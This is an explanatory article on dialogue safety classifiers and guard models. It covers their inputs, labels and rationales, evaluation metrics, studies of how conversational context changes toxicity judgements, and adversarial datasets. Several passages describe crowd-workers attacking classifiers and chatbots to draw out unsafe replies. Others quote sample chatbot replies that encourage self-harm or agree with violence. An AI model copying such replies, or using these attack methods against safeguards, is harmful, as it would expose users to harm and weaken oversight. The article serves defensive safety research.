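# Dialogue Safety Classifiers: Multi-Turn Context, Safety Labels and Free-Form Rationales

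## What does a dialogue safety classifier decide?

A dialogue safety classifier is a program that decides whether something said in a conversation is unsafe. The operator's rules determine what counts as unsafe, and they usually cover threats, hate, encouragement of self-harm and help with crimes. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to screen both users' messages and the chatbot's replies.

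A message in a conversation is harder to judge than a lone comment because its meaning depends partly on the messages before it. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) gave the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is inoffensive by itself but hurtful as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?". A classifier that receives only the reply can only guess, however well trained it is, since the same words could be encouraging someone to apply for a job. Each message by one speaker is a turn, or utterance, and its context is the earlier turns that a classifier or human annotator sees along with it. A turn that is safe when read alone but unsafe in context shows context-sensitive unsafety.

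A classifier could not learn to judge messages in context from the datasets of the late 2010s. Dinan and colleagues describe the main ones: comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, over 24,000 tweets, and some 15,000 Facebook comments. All three consist of single comments labeled for toxicity, hate or aggression, without the discussions they came from. Dinan and colleagues therefore collected replies that people wrote to be offensive in a given conversation. Most classifiers for chatbots are now guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to classify messages to and from another model as safe or unsafe. A guard model can take a whole conversation as input. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) accepts up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a novel.

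### Input

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the complete input for one guard model, Llama Guard 4. The input first tells the model to check for unsafe content in the messages of one speaker, either "User" or "Agent" (the chatbot). It then lists forbidden categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm, and gives the conversation with the speaker's role before every turn. It ends with an instruction to assess only the last message by the chosen speaker. The developer must leave out the chatbot's answer when checking a user's message, but must include the user's message for context when checking the answer.

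The roles matter because the rules differ for users and chatbots. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its rules flag user messages that raise a potentially harmful topic or try to draw out an unsafe answer, and chatbot replies that deliver harmful information or advice. One category, jailbreak (an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions), applies only to users.

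Some classifiers take a written policy as input along with the content to be classified. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models of this kind, which let a developer change the policy without retraining. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without access to the policy behind the labels, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. However, OpenAI found that traditional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models.

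Designers also choose how far back the context should go. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which a user shows faint signs of harmful intent in one conversation and later makes a request in another that would look ordinary without those signs. For these cases, OpenAI has a model write short factual notes, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time.

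### Output

A dialogue safety classifier outputs at least a label, safe or unsafe. A guard model may label the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the user asks how to steal money from a building and the chatbot declines, so the expected output marks the message unsafe and the reply safe. If the chatbot offers a plan for the theft, both are unsafe. According to the benchmark paper *TRACE* (2026), PolyGuard also predicts whether the reply is a refusal.

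Two labels are sometimes too few, so Qwen3Guard adds a third, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the situation or on whose policy applies. Operators can choose to treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

Besides the label, many guard models name the category that the message violates, and some return a score. Shieldstral, released with Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), receives a yes-or-no question about the content, such as whether it promotes physical violence. The software takes the values the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word and converts them into a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks the threshold above which a message counts as unsafe, or sorts messages by score and sends the highest-scoring ones to a person. A classifier can also output a rationale for its verdict.

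Labels also differ in scope. A turn-level label applies to one turn, and the person or model assigning it may or may not have seen the context. A dialogue-level label applies to the whole conversation. Two other terms describe when a conversation went wrong. The first harm-enabling turn is the earliest turn at which the conversation so far gives a user enough to carry out a harm. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, instead uses the first offending turn, which is the earliest chatbot reply that a judge cites as evidence that the conversation is unsafe. That reply can be offensive or manipulative without helping a user carry out a harm.

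### Where the classifier sits

A classifier can check the user's message before the chatbot answers, the chatbot's answer before the user sees it, or stored conversations afterwards.

The classifier answers different questions at the first two points, and *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) formalizes the difference. A guard that is given only the prompt *p* estimates whether the prompt is malicious, while a guard that is also given the response *r* estimates whether the response goes along with a malicious intent. Only the second estimate depends on the chatbot, since one model may refuse a request that another fulfils. A guard can also check the first *k* tokens of a response while the chatbot is still generating it, and the user receives the full response only if no check raises an alarm. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks every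 token as it appears.

Checks made during a conversation have to be fast and use little compute. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that catch nearly everything in the domain, then passes what they catch to a slower model that reasons about the policy. The slower model sometimes runs in the background while the conversation continues. Developers can also use a verdict to steer the chatbot's answer instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can add instructions to its chatbot's prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. It stops the chatbot from answering only in a narrow set of cases.

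Stored conversations can also be analysed together. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose behaviour seems harmful only in aggregate. Anthropic also built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In real use, it flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, and reviewing several flagged conversations together showed that they were harmless. People also read stored chats, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

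### Four things called explanations

Researchers and vendors use "explanation" for at least four kinds of text, and evidence about one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

A free-form rationale justifies the label in ordinary sentences. For the reply in the opening example, it might be, "The other person has asked about hurting themselves, and this message urges them to go ahead." A person or a model can write the rationale before or after choosing the label.

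A rule of thumb is a one-sentence social norm, such as "It's wrong to encourage someone to hurt themselves." It states a general principle but doesn't explain how the message breaks it. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a cultural norm expressed as a judgment on an action, and covers two datasets that use such rules. The Moral Integrity Corpus attaches them to about 38,000 pairs of a question and a chatbot's answer. ProsocialDialog has about 58,000 longer dialogues, with rules of thumb as well as safety labels and reasons for those labels.

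A highlighted span is part of the message itself. LR-Guard, the guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), must copy the exact unsafe words of a prompt as its explanation. A reader can easily check that those words appear in the prompt. But this format works badly when a message is unsafe only because of its context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" contains no unsafe words to copy.

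A reasoning trace is text that a model generates before its verdict and that can affect the verdict. It doesn't have to be written for a reader. In a trace that NVIDIA published for a question about supplements and cholesterol, a few sentences cover the policy, which allows general health advice. More than half of the trace is about whether the output should include a line on the reply, although there was no reply.

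A model writes a trace before its verdict, so the trace can influence the verdict, but the model may still give the verdict it would have given without the trace. A rationale written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what the verdict depended on, rather than just sounding right.

### Measuring a classifier

Suppose that people have labelled 1,000 messages, that 50 of them are unsafe, and that a classifier then goes through all 1,000.

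| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that it wrongly flags, 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, 40 of 78, or 51%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.625. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 95.2%. It is a poor guide when unsafe messages are rare, because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 95% here.

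Precision also depends on how rare unsafe messages are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier with the recall and false positive rate in the table would flag 400 of those 500, but also 39,980 safe messages, so its precision would drop from 51% to 1%. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

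Test sets seldom contain harmful and safe material in realistic proportions. Anthropic's nuclear classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts in a synthetic test, with no false positives and an accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures are possible only if nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far larger share than in real traffic. False positive rates also depend on which safe material is tested. NVIDIA tested its guard model on three general benchmarks of images and text, assuming that everything in them was safe, and found false positive rates of 3%, 6% and 0.1%.

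If the classifier returns a score, each threshold produces a different table. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. To compare classifiers, researchers often report recall at a fixed false positive rate. If raising the threshold cuts the wrongly flagged messages from 38 to 19, the false positive rate falls to 2%. If the classifier still catches 30 of the 50 unsafe messages, its recall at that rate is 60%. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Part of that area comes from thresholds with far more false alarms than any operator would accept, so a classifier can have a high AUROC but poor recall at a 1% or 2% false positive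 rate.

Moving the line between safe and unsafe can change F1 a great deal. On the prompts of Aegis, a safety benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two benchmarks evidently drew the line in different places. The model's published average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark, but an operator with unlabelled traffic could not choose the mode this way.

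Small test sets also add uncertainty. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, used 100 harmful exchanges per category. In the privacy category, the general-purpose model Mistral Large 3 caught 78.8% and Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 93%. Their 95% intervals, 70% to 86% and 86% to 97%, meet at 86% despite the 14-point gap between the two scores.

All these measures treat the human labels as the truth, but people disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). If the rows of the table are one annotator's labels and the columns are another's, the two agree on 95.2% of the messages. If each had assigned as many "unsafe" labels as they did, but at random, they would still have agreed on 88%, so kappa is (0.952 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or 0.60. Krippendorff's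 alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it also works with more than two annotators or with missing labels. Here it is also 0.60. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

Raw agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. At 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if the clinicians approved of half the replies, but only 0.19 if they approved of 80%.

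## How often do earlier messages change what people judge toxic?

To measure the effect of context directly, several research teams between 2020 and 2022 had people label the same comments with and without the preceding messages. The comments came from Wikipedia, Twitter, news sites and Reddit. Between 5% and 38% of the labels changed, and the teams disagree about whether context makes comments look more toxic or less. In this literature, "toxic" roughly means rude enough to make people leave a discussion, though some of the teams asked about abuse or hate instead.

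### Four experiments

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had crowd-workers judge 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of 23 workers saw only the comments. Another 19 also saw the discussion's title and the parent, which is the message that a comment replies to. Three workers from each group judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. The workers found 11 comments toxic without context (4.4%) and 16 with it (6.4%). Nine comments became toxic and four stopped being toxic, so context changed 13 labels (5.2%). Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the rise is statistically significant, but 13 changes are very few. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time. The team also had workers label 10,000 other comments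 without context and a different 10,000 with it. The toxic share was again higher with context (1.5%) than without it (0.6%), but the two sets contained different comments, so they can't show how many labels context changed.

On Twitter, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found the opposite. They took 8,018 tweets from an existing dataset, each with at least one earlier tweet in its thread. Three crowd-workers judged each tweet after seeing all the earlier tweets that the team could still retrieve. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. Workers called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without context and 800 (10%) with it. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, later counted 1,070 tweets (13.3%) whose label had changed.

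Swearing explains much of the drop. In one of Menini and colleagues' examples, a user tweets about an angry phone call they are about to make, and someone replies as the person being called, swearing and hanging up. The reply looks aggressive by itself but is obviously a joke when read after the first tweet. The correlation between a tweet containing a swear word and workers judging it abusive was 0.77 when they saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw it in context.

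In the study by Menini and colleagues, seeing the context lowered the share of tweets that workers called abusive by about eight percentage points, whatever the thread's length. The share was 12% with context and 20% without it when there was one earlier tweet, 10% and 18% when there were two to five, and 6% and 14% when there were six or more. The paper also reports that tweets look less abusive the longer the context is, but the threads themselves evidently differed, because workers who saw no context also called tweets from long threads abusive less often.

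Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, took 10,000 news-site comments that raters had already judged alone and had five new raters judge each one with its parent comment. A comment's score was the share of raters who found it toxic. In context, the score stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. In one example, the parent complains that "they" have ruined the environment in their own country and are now coming to do the same here, and the reply accuses someone of "innate bigotry and racism". Of the raters who saw only the reply, 70% found it toxic, but none of those who also saw the parent did.

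The yes-or-no toxicity label changed for 5.3% of the news comments when raters saw the parent comment. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reanalysed nearly all the news comments, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. By that rule, 7.2% were toxic without the parent and 1.2% with it. That drop means at least 6% of labels changed, not 5.3%, so the two papers probably treat tied votes differently.

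Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found by far the largest effect. They collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments and replies in which one of the two contained a hate word. Annotators labelled each reply as hate, neutral or counter-hate, which means challenging someone else's hate. Separate groups did this with and without seeing the parent comment, and 38.3% of the labels differed. For example, "The poor mail carrier in that neighborhood doesn't deserve that" looks neutral alone but is counter-hate as a reply to a comment about fouling a woman's mailbox. Of the replies that annotators labelled counter-hate in context, 55% looked neutral without it.

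In Yu and colleagues' table, 34.2% of the replies judged hateful in context were judged neutral when shown alone. Their text says the reverse, that context turned many hateful replies neutral, but only the table fits the total number of replies with each label. The table implies that context raised the share of replies judged hateful from about 25% to 28%.

| Study | Material | Context shown | Toxic without context | Toxic with context | Labels changed |
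|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | All earlier tweets available | 18% | 10% | 13.3% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | Parent | 7.2% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies | Parent | about 25% (hate) | 28% (hate) | 38.3% |

The Reddit figure is not comparable with the others. The Reddit comments were found by searching for hate words, which brings up arguments where a reply is hard to interpret without the earlier messages. They were also judged using three possible labels instead of two, which leaves more room for a judgment to change.

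### Does context make comments look more toxic or less?

Later papers have not resolved this disagreement. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse in social media, presents the Wikipedia and Twitter results as contrasting findings. Xenos and colleagues describe the drop in their data as consistent with the 2020 Wikipedia paper, which some of them co-wrote, but that paper reports a rise.

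The Wikipedia and Twitter results are closer than they look. The number of changed tweets and the two totals together imply that 871 tweets lost the abusive label in context and 199 gained it. The rates can then be compared:

| | Wikipedia | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic alone, not toxic in context | 4 of 11 (36%) | 871 of 1,472 (59%) |
| Not toxic alone, toxic in context | 9 of 239 (4%) | 199 of 6,546 (3%) |

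A comment that looked harmless on its own was about equally likely on both sites to be judged toxic once people saw the earlier messages, but the Twitter data had many more comments that could lose the toxic label. At the Twitter rates, six or seven of the 11 toxic Wikipedia comments would have lost the label and about seven of the other 239 would have gained it, leaving the total almost unchanged. Whether context raises or lowers the number of toxic labels therefore depends heavily on how many comments look toxic without it. Where friendly swearing is common, context mostly removes the label.

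This doesn't explain the news comments. At the Twitter rates, their toxic share would have fallen from 7.2% to about 5.8%, but it fell to 1.2%. A difference between the raters is a likelier cause. Xenos and colleagues showed the parent comments to a new group, selected for high accuracy, who may just have been more lenient. The Wikipedia study also used separate groups. Its workers with context also had to judge whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic, which may have made them more alert to toxicity. Only Menini and colleagues drew on the same pool of workers for both rounds, so the drop they found is the best evidence that context itself changes judgments.

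### How many labels really depend on context?

A label can also change because people are inconsistent. A control would be to have two groups label the same comments without context and count the differences, but none of the four teams reports doing this.

The Twitter data give a rough estimate of how many labels would change if three new workers judged the same tweets with the same context. In the round with context, pairs of workers agreed about a tweet 85.6% of the time. All three pairs agree when a vote is unanimous, and one pair in three agrees when it is two to one, so about 22% of the tweets must have had a two-to-one vote. If each new worker had a two-in-three chance of siding with the original majority on those tweets, the new vote would reverse the verdict on about a quarter of them (7 in 27), changing 5.6% of all labels.

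Anuchitanukul and colleagues approached the problem by rereading. One of the three went through all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed and sorted them by the reason for the change:

| Reason | Share of changed labels | Share of all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Context was needed to judge the tweet | 55% | 7.3% |
| The label without context was wrong, and context wasn't needed | 21% | 2.8% |
| The label with context was wrong, possibly because the context misled the workers | 10% | 1.3% |
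| The tweet was unclear either way, so the choice was arbitrary | 14% | 1.9% |

On this reading, about 7.3% of all tweets truly needed context. Another 6.0% changed label for other reasons, which is close to the rough estimate of 5.6% for inconsistency. (Anuchitanukul and colleagues put the changed labels at 12% of the total, but 1,070 of 8,018 is 13.3%.) The 7.3% figure is one person's judgement and covers only tweets whose label changed. If the workers overlooked a context that mattered, the label probably stayed the same and nobody reread the tweet.

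The rereading also suggests why context matters. In a random sample of 250 tweets whose labels changed, excluding the arbitrary cases, 69% of those that lost the toxic label followed a neutral conversation, and they tended to contain swear words used only for emphasis. Of those that gained the label, 42% followed a negative conversation. About 13% of the toxic tweets in the sample contained sarcasm that only the context revealed.

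Context doesn't necessarily make annotators agree more. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. Yu and colleagues removed the labels of their least reliable annotators one by one to reach an alpha of 0.6, but 2,095 of their 6,846 replies still fell short of it. Some of this disagreement is about how to read a comment rather than what came before it. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), Arhin, Baldini and colleagues relabelled 100 comments from each of three toxicity datasets in several ways: strictly by the words, more leniently, and as if a member of the group mentioned had written the comment. The labels changed with the reading, but telling annotators which reading to use did not reliably make them agree.

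### Do annotators read the context?

All these figures depend on annotators reading what they are shown, and crowd-workers often don't. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed more of the discussion in preliminary tests, workers tended to ignore the context completely. The extra question about the parent was meant to prevent this, and the final study showed only the parent and the title partly for the same reason. Xenos and colleagues also showed only the parent, partly because it is hard to make sure people have considered anything longer.

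Yu and colleagues used delays to encourage annotators to read both the parent comment and the reply. Annotators saw the parent first and had to wait a few seconds, depending on its length, before they could click to see the reply. They then had to wait again before they could submit a label. This may be another reason so many of their labels changed.

Menini and colleagues told workers to consider the whole thread and checked their work by including one tweet with a known label in every five. These checks catch careless workers, but not necessarily those who skip the context. The eight-point drop at every thread length could also occur if workers read only the last message or two. If so, the experiment provides little evidence of how a long context affects their judgments.

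More recent guidelines put more weight on context but still rely largely on instructions. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning, annotators read a Reddit post and its comment thread before answering questions about a highlighted comment. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers spoken dialogues, raters get both audio and a transcript and are told to consider all turns, not only the last.

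### Conversations with chatbots

Forum comments differ from chatbot conversations, where the two sides take turns and the user often wants something done. Most recent annotation studies on chatbots assume that context matters and include it in the labeling, so they can't show how often context changes a label.

The closest thing to an experiment comparing judgements with and without context is CASE-Bench, a 2025 dataset by Sun and colleagues. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes it as 450 requests in 45 categories, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and 21 annotators for every pair of request and context. *Useless but Safe?* reuses the dataset but leaves out four categories, which leaves 41 in which context could make a difference. In one of the dropped categories, child-related crimes, annotators found every request unsafe whatever the context. In the other three, which include evading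 law enforcement, their judgements didn't shift significantly. The contexts are descriptions of a situation, written to be safe or unsafe, rather than earlier turns. They show that context can change a judgement, but not how often it does so in ordinary chats.

Studies of real or simulated chats usually fix the amount of context in advance. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels each reply from the companion chatbot Replika relative to the user's preceding message, because a reply that supports someone with a minor worry can harm someone in acute danger. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) also pairs each reply with a single message, and uses a language model to score the pairs. The pairs' average scores closely tracked the scores of whole conversations. But according to the paper, this comparison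 doesn't measure how earlier context changes the meaning of a reply, because that would require scoring each reply again with more of the conversation.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled a fifth of the study's companion-chatbot dialogues using windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns, and the larger findings held at every length. However, the labels describe users' states and the chatbot's actions, not safety. The study also had no condition without context, so it can't show how much the last few turns matter.

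Annotators also disagree about where in a conversation the risk begins. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), when at least two annotators agreed about a conversation, they marked the same turn as the start of the risk in only 61.3% of cases. The study counts a turn as unsafe if even one annotator flagged it. This is a cautious choice for mental health, but it turns many disagreements about context into unsafe labels. ProsocialDialog instead uses graded labels that reflect how its annotators voted.

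Another problem is that several of these studies use language models as annotators, and context can affect models' judgements differently from people's. Yue and Vance measured how many times more often people and models judged a reply toxic when its parent was toxic than when it wasn't. Seeing the parent raised this ratio from 2.48 to 3.36 for people but lowered it from 1.46 to 1.24 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The ratio also fell for two open models. The models judged a toxic reply less toxic when they saw it next to a toxic parent. The comparison uses news comments, and chats may differ, but it is a reason not to rely on models alone to measure how context affects human judgement.

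### Why did early classifiers gain so little?

Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without the parent comment and tested them all on labels from workers who had seen it. Including the parent made no consistent difference. Versions of BERT, a Google language model, had an AUROC of 73 to 76 (out of 100) without the parent and 73 to 75 with it. The AUROC of Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, rose from 79.3 to 81.9 when the researchers put the parent in front of the comment, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

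Their explanation is that context-sensitive comments are rare. If 5% of labels depend on context, a classifier that never sees the context but is otherwise perfect still scores at least 95%. Reading the context can add at most five points, which a small test may not detect.

However, high accuracy can hide many missed toxic comments. A classifier that exactly reproduced the labels the 250 Wikipedia comments received without context would match the labels given with context on 237 comments, or 94.8%. But it would catch only seven of the 16 comments labeled toxic with context, for a recall of 44% and an F1 of 0.52. Context therefore had plenty of room to improve results on measures other than accuracy, such as AUROC.

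The shortage of examples was probably the greater problem. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, so a classifier had about 90 toxic comments to learn from and each test set had about 30. Context would have affected the label of only some of these. With so few examples, a classifier could hardly learn to use the parent comment, and the test could hardly detect any resulting improvement.

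In Menini and colleagues' experiments, BERT's F1, averaged over the abusive and non-abusive classes, was 0.893 for tweets alone and at most 0.766 with context. The first score is measured against labels given without context, and the second against labels given with it. The drop shows that labels given in context are harder to predict, since swear words alone no longer indicate the label, but it doesn't show that adding context to the input hurts the classifier.

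For a fair comparison, Anuchitanukul and colleagues used the same tweets and labels for every classifier, after removing the arbitrary cases and correcting the labels where context had misled the workers. F1 for the toxic class was 0.403 without context and 0.413 for the best model with it. Joining the context and the tweet into one text lowered F1 to 0.383. On the tweets whose label had changed, F1 was 0.194 without context and 0.220 for the best model with it, and the classifier without context wrongly flagged 71% of the non-toxic ones.

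Xenos and colleagues found a clearer benefit for comments where context mattered. Adding the parent comment reduced Perspective's error when seeing the parent changed the share of raters who found a comment toxic by at least 20 percentage points, but not across all comments. They also trained a model to predict from a comment alone how much its parent would change raters' judgments, and used it to search for more such comments. Of the 250 comments it picked, 39.6% were context-sensitive by a looser criterion than a changed yes-or-no label, compared with 17.2% of 250 random ones.

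Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because 38.3% of labels in the Reddit data depended on whether annotators saw the parent. A classifier that was otherwise perfect but lacked the parent would be right only about 62% of the time. Yet when Yu and colleagues gave the parent to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, its accuracy rose only from 59% to 62%. With extra training data, the average F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.64. Almost half of the errors that the parent corrected were on replies that lacked the necessary information. But including the parent did not ensure that the model could relate the reply to it. The best model still made mistakes with negation and rhetorical questions, which together made up 55% of the errors that the team examined.

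## Can a classifier learn to spot replies that are unsafe only in context?

Real comment threads contain few context-sensitive cases, so several teams built datasets in which such cases are common. Classifiers trained on these datasets use the context, which improves their F1 by 2.5 to 13.4 points (out of 100), depending heavily on how the team collected its examples.

### Build it, break it, fix it

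Dinan and colleagues paid crowd-workers to attack a classifier, then retrained it on the attacks that worked:

1. Build: train BERT to separate offensive from safe messages, using the Wikipedia comments.
2. Break: ask workers for messages that they find offensive but the classifier marks as safe. "Offensive" meant not OK to send in a friendly chat with someone you had just met online.
3. Fix: train a new classifier on the old data plus the successful attacks, then return to step 2.

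The first three rounds used single messages without context and produced 1,000 attacks each. After the first round, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. Workers succeeded in an average of 4.56 out of five attempts in round one (with two tries per attempt), but only 1.6 in round three.

The researchers then added context by showing workers part of a friendly chat between two people and asking them to continue it with an offensive reply. The newest classifier, which read only the reply, became easier to fool again, and the average score went back up to 2.89. The share of messages that both classifiers passed rose from 18.3% in round three to 76.8%. In one chat, someone mentions that they love to read, and the worker answers "reading the menu doesnt count". Only 1.6% of the offensive replies contained profanity.

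This round produced 3,000 offensive replies. Dinan and colleagues mixed them with 27,000 safe replies and trained three kinds of classifier, with and without the earlier turns. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Classifier | F1 without context | F1 with context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 | −13.5 |
| BERT, history and reply run together | 56.8 | 60.5 | +3.7 |
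| BERT with segment embeddings | 59.0 | 66.4 | +7.4 |

The weakest model, fastText, got worse because of how it combines words. It represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), averages the vectors and applies a linear classifier to the average. For a text of *n* words with vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the score is *b* + (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*v*ᵢ, where *w* and *b* are learned. Each word therefore moves the score in the same direction whatever the other words are, so "Yes, you should definitely do it!" moves it the same way after a question about self-harm as after a question about a job. Adding the history doesn't change how fastText interprets the reply, but it reduces the reply's share of the average. In the chat about reading, the reply supplies only five of the 42 words. The histories were friendly whether or not the reply was offensive, so they added mostly noise.

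BERT can relate each word to every other word, which lets the question affect how it processes the answer. But when the history and the reply form one continuous text, nothing marks which part to judge. Segment embeddings solve this. The model adds one learned vector to every word of the history and a different one to every word of the reply, so the same word has a different representation in each place. BERT's original training already used such vectors, for a task in which it predicted whether one sentence followed another. With segment embeddings, the gain from context doubled. (Without any history to mark off, the two versions of BERT should score about the same. The 2.2-point difference between them gives an idea of the noise.)

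The F1 of 59.0 without context is far above the 18 that a classifier would get by flagging everything, so the reply alone evidently contains strong clues about whether it is offensive. One reason is that the replies had to look safe to a classifier, but nobody checked whether they also looked safe to people. Another is that the offensive replies came from workers trying to trick a machine, while the safe ones came from ConvAI2, a collection of chats in which strangers get to know each other. A classifier can learn to tell these two kinds of writing apart without learning anything about context.

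### Attacking the chatbot instead

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) argued in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* that safety data should come from conversations with chatbots, because the classifier will be used there. They asked crowd-workers to chat with a bot for 14 turns and get it to say something unsafe. Each worker marked the bot's replies as safe or unsafe, and three other annotators checked the labels. The dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), has 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

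*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the paper, analysed which attacks succeed. When the instructions advised workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics rather than swear, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages but the bots gave more unsafe replies. Context might be expected to matter when an unsafe reply follows an innocent-looking question.

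Context mattered only a little. A classifier trained on the older datasets had an F1 of 60.7 on BAD's test set. Adding BAD's training messages without their context raised this to 78.3, and restoring the context added another 2.5 points, for an F1 of 80.8. Xu and colleagues conclude that collecting the data adversarially mattered most. However, the new training data also resemble the test data much more closely than the old data do, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Either way, a classifier can recognise most of the offensive messages in BAD without seeing the earlier conversation.

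The classifier still made BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, safer. Xu and colleagues used it to check both the user's messages and the bot's replies. When it flagged either, the bot changed the subject to a random safe topic. On 180 adversarial dialogues, the share of safe replies rose from 55% to 94.4%, and people found the bot about as engaging as before.

There seem to be no scores on these datasets for the guard models of 2025 and 2026. The latest broad comparison that includes BAD is probably *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024). Of the models it tested, MD-Judge had the highest F1 on BAD, at 65.2, and Llama Guard 2 had 55.2. None of the models had been trained on BAD. The 2021 classifier is more than 20 times smaller than MD-Judge but scores over 15 points higher, probably because it was trained on the same kind of conversation, labeled by the same standard for what is offensive.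 The gap therefore doesn't show that the guard models are worse at using context.

The old data are still useful for training. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose development data included BAD, the multi-turn replies from Dinan and colleagues, and ProsocialDialog. The winning team, which apparently fine-tuned its models on this material, reached an AUROC of 0.965 on a multilingual test, compared with 0.810 for the small guard model Llama Guard 3 1B. But the test conversations came from other datasets, so the result doesn't show how well the winning models would do on the old ones.

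### DiaSafety

Neither dataset guarantees that an unsafe reply looks safe on its own. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, made this a requirement for their dataset, DiaSafety. They distinguish six ways in which a harmless-looking reply from a chatbot can be unsafe:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Offending User | Answering "Aren't you?" when a user calls the bot a troll |
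| Risk Ignorance | Treating a user's thoughts of self-harm as a reasonable option |
| Unauthorized Expertise | Answering a question about pneumonia as a doctor would |
| Toxicity Agreement | Saying "I agree" to a user who applauds violence |
| Biased Opinion | Guessing that a country's people are lazy when a user mentions flying over it |
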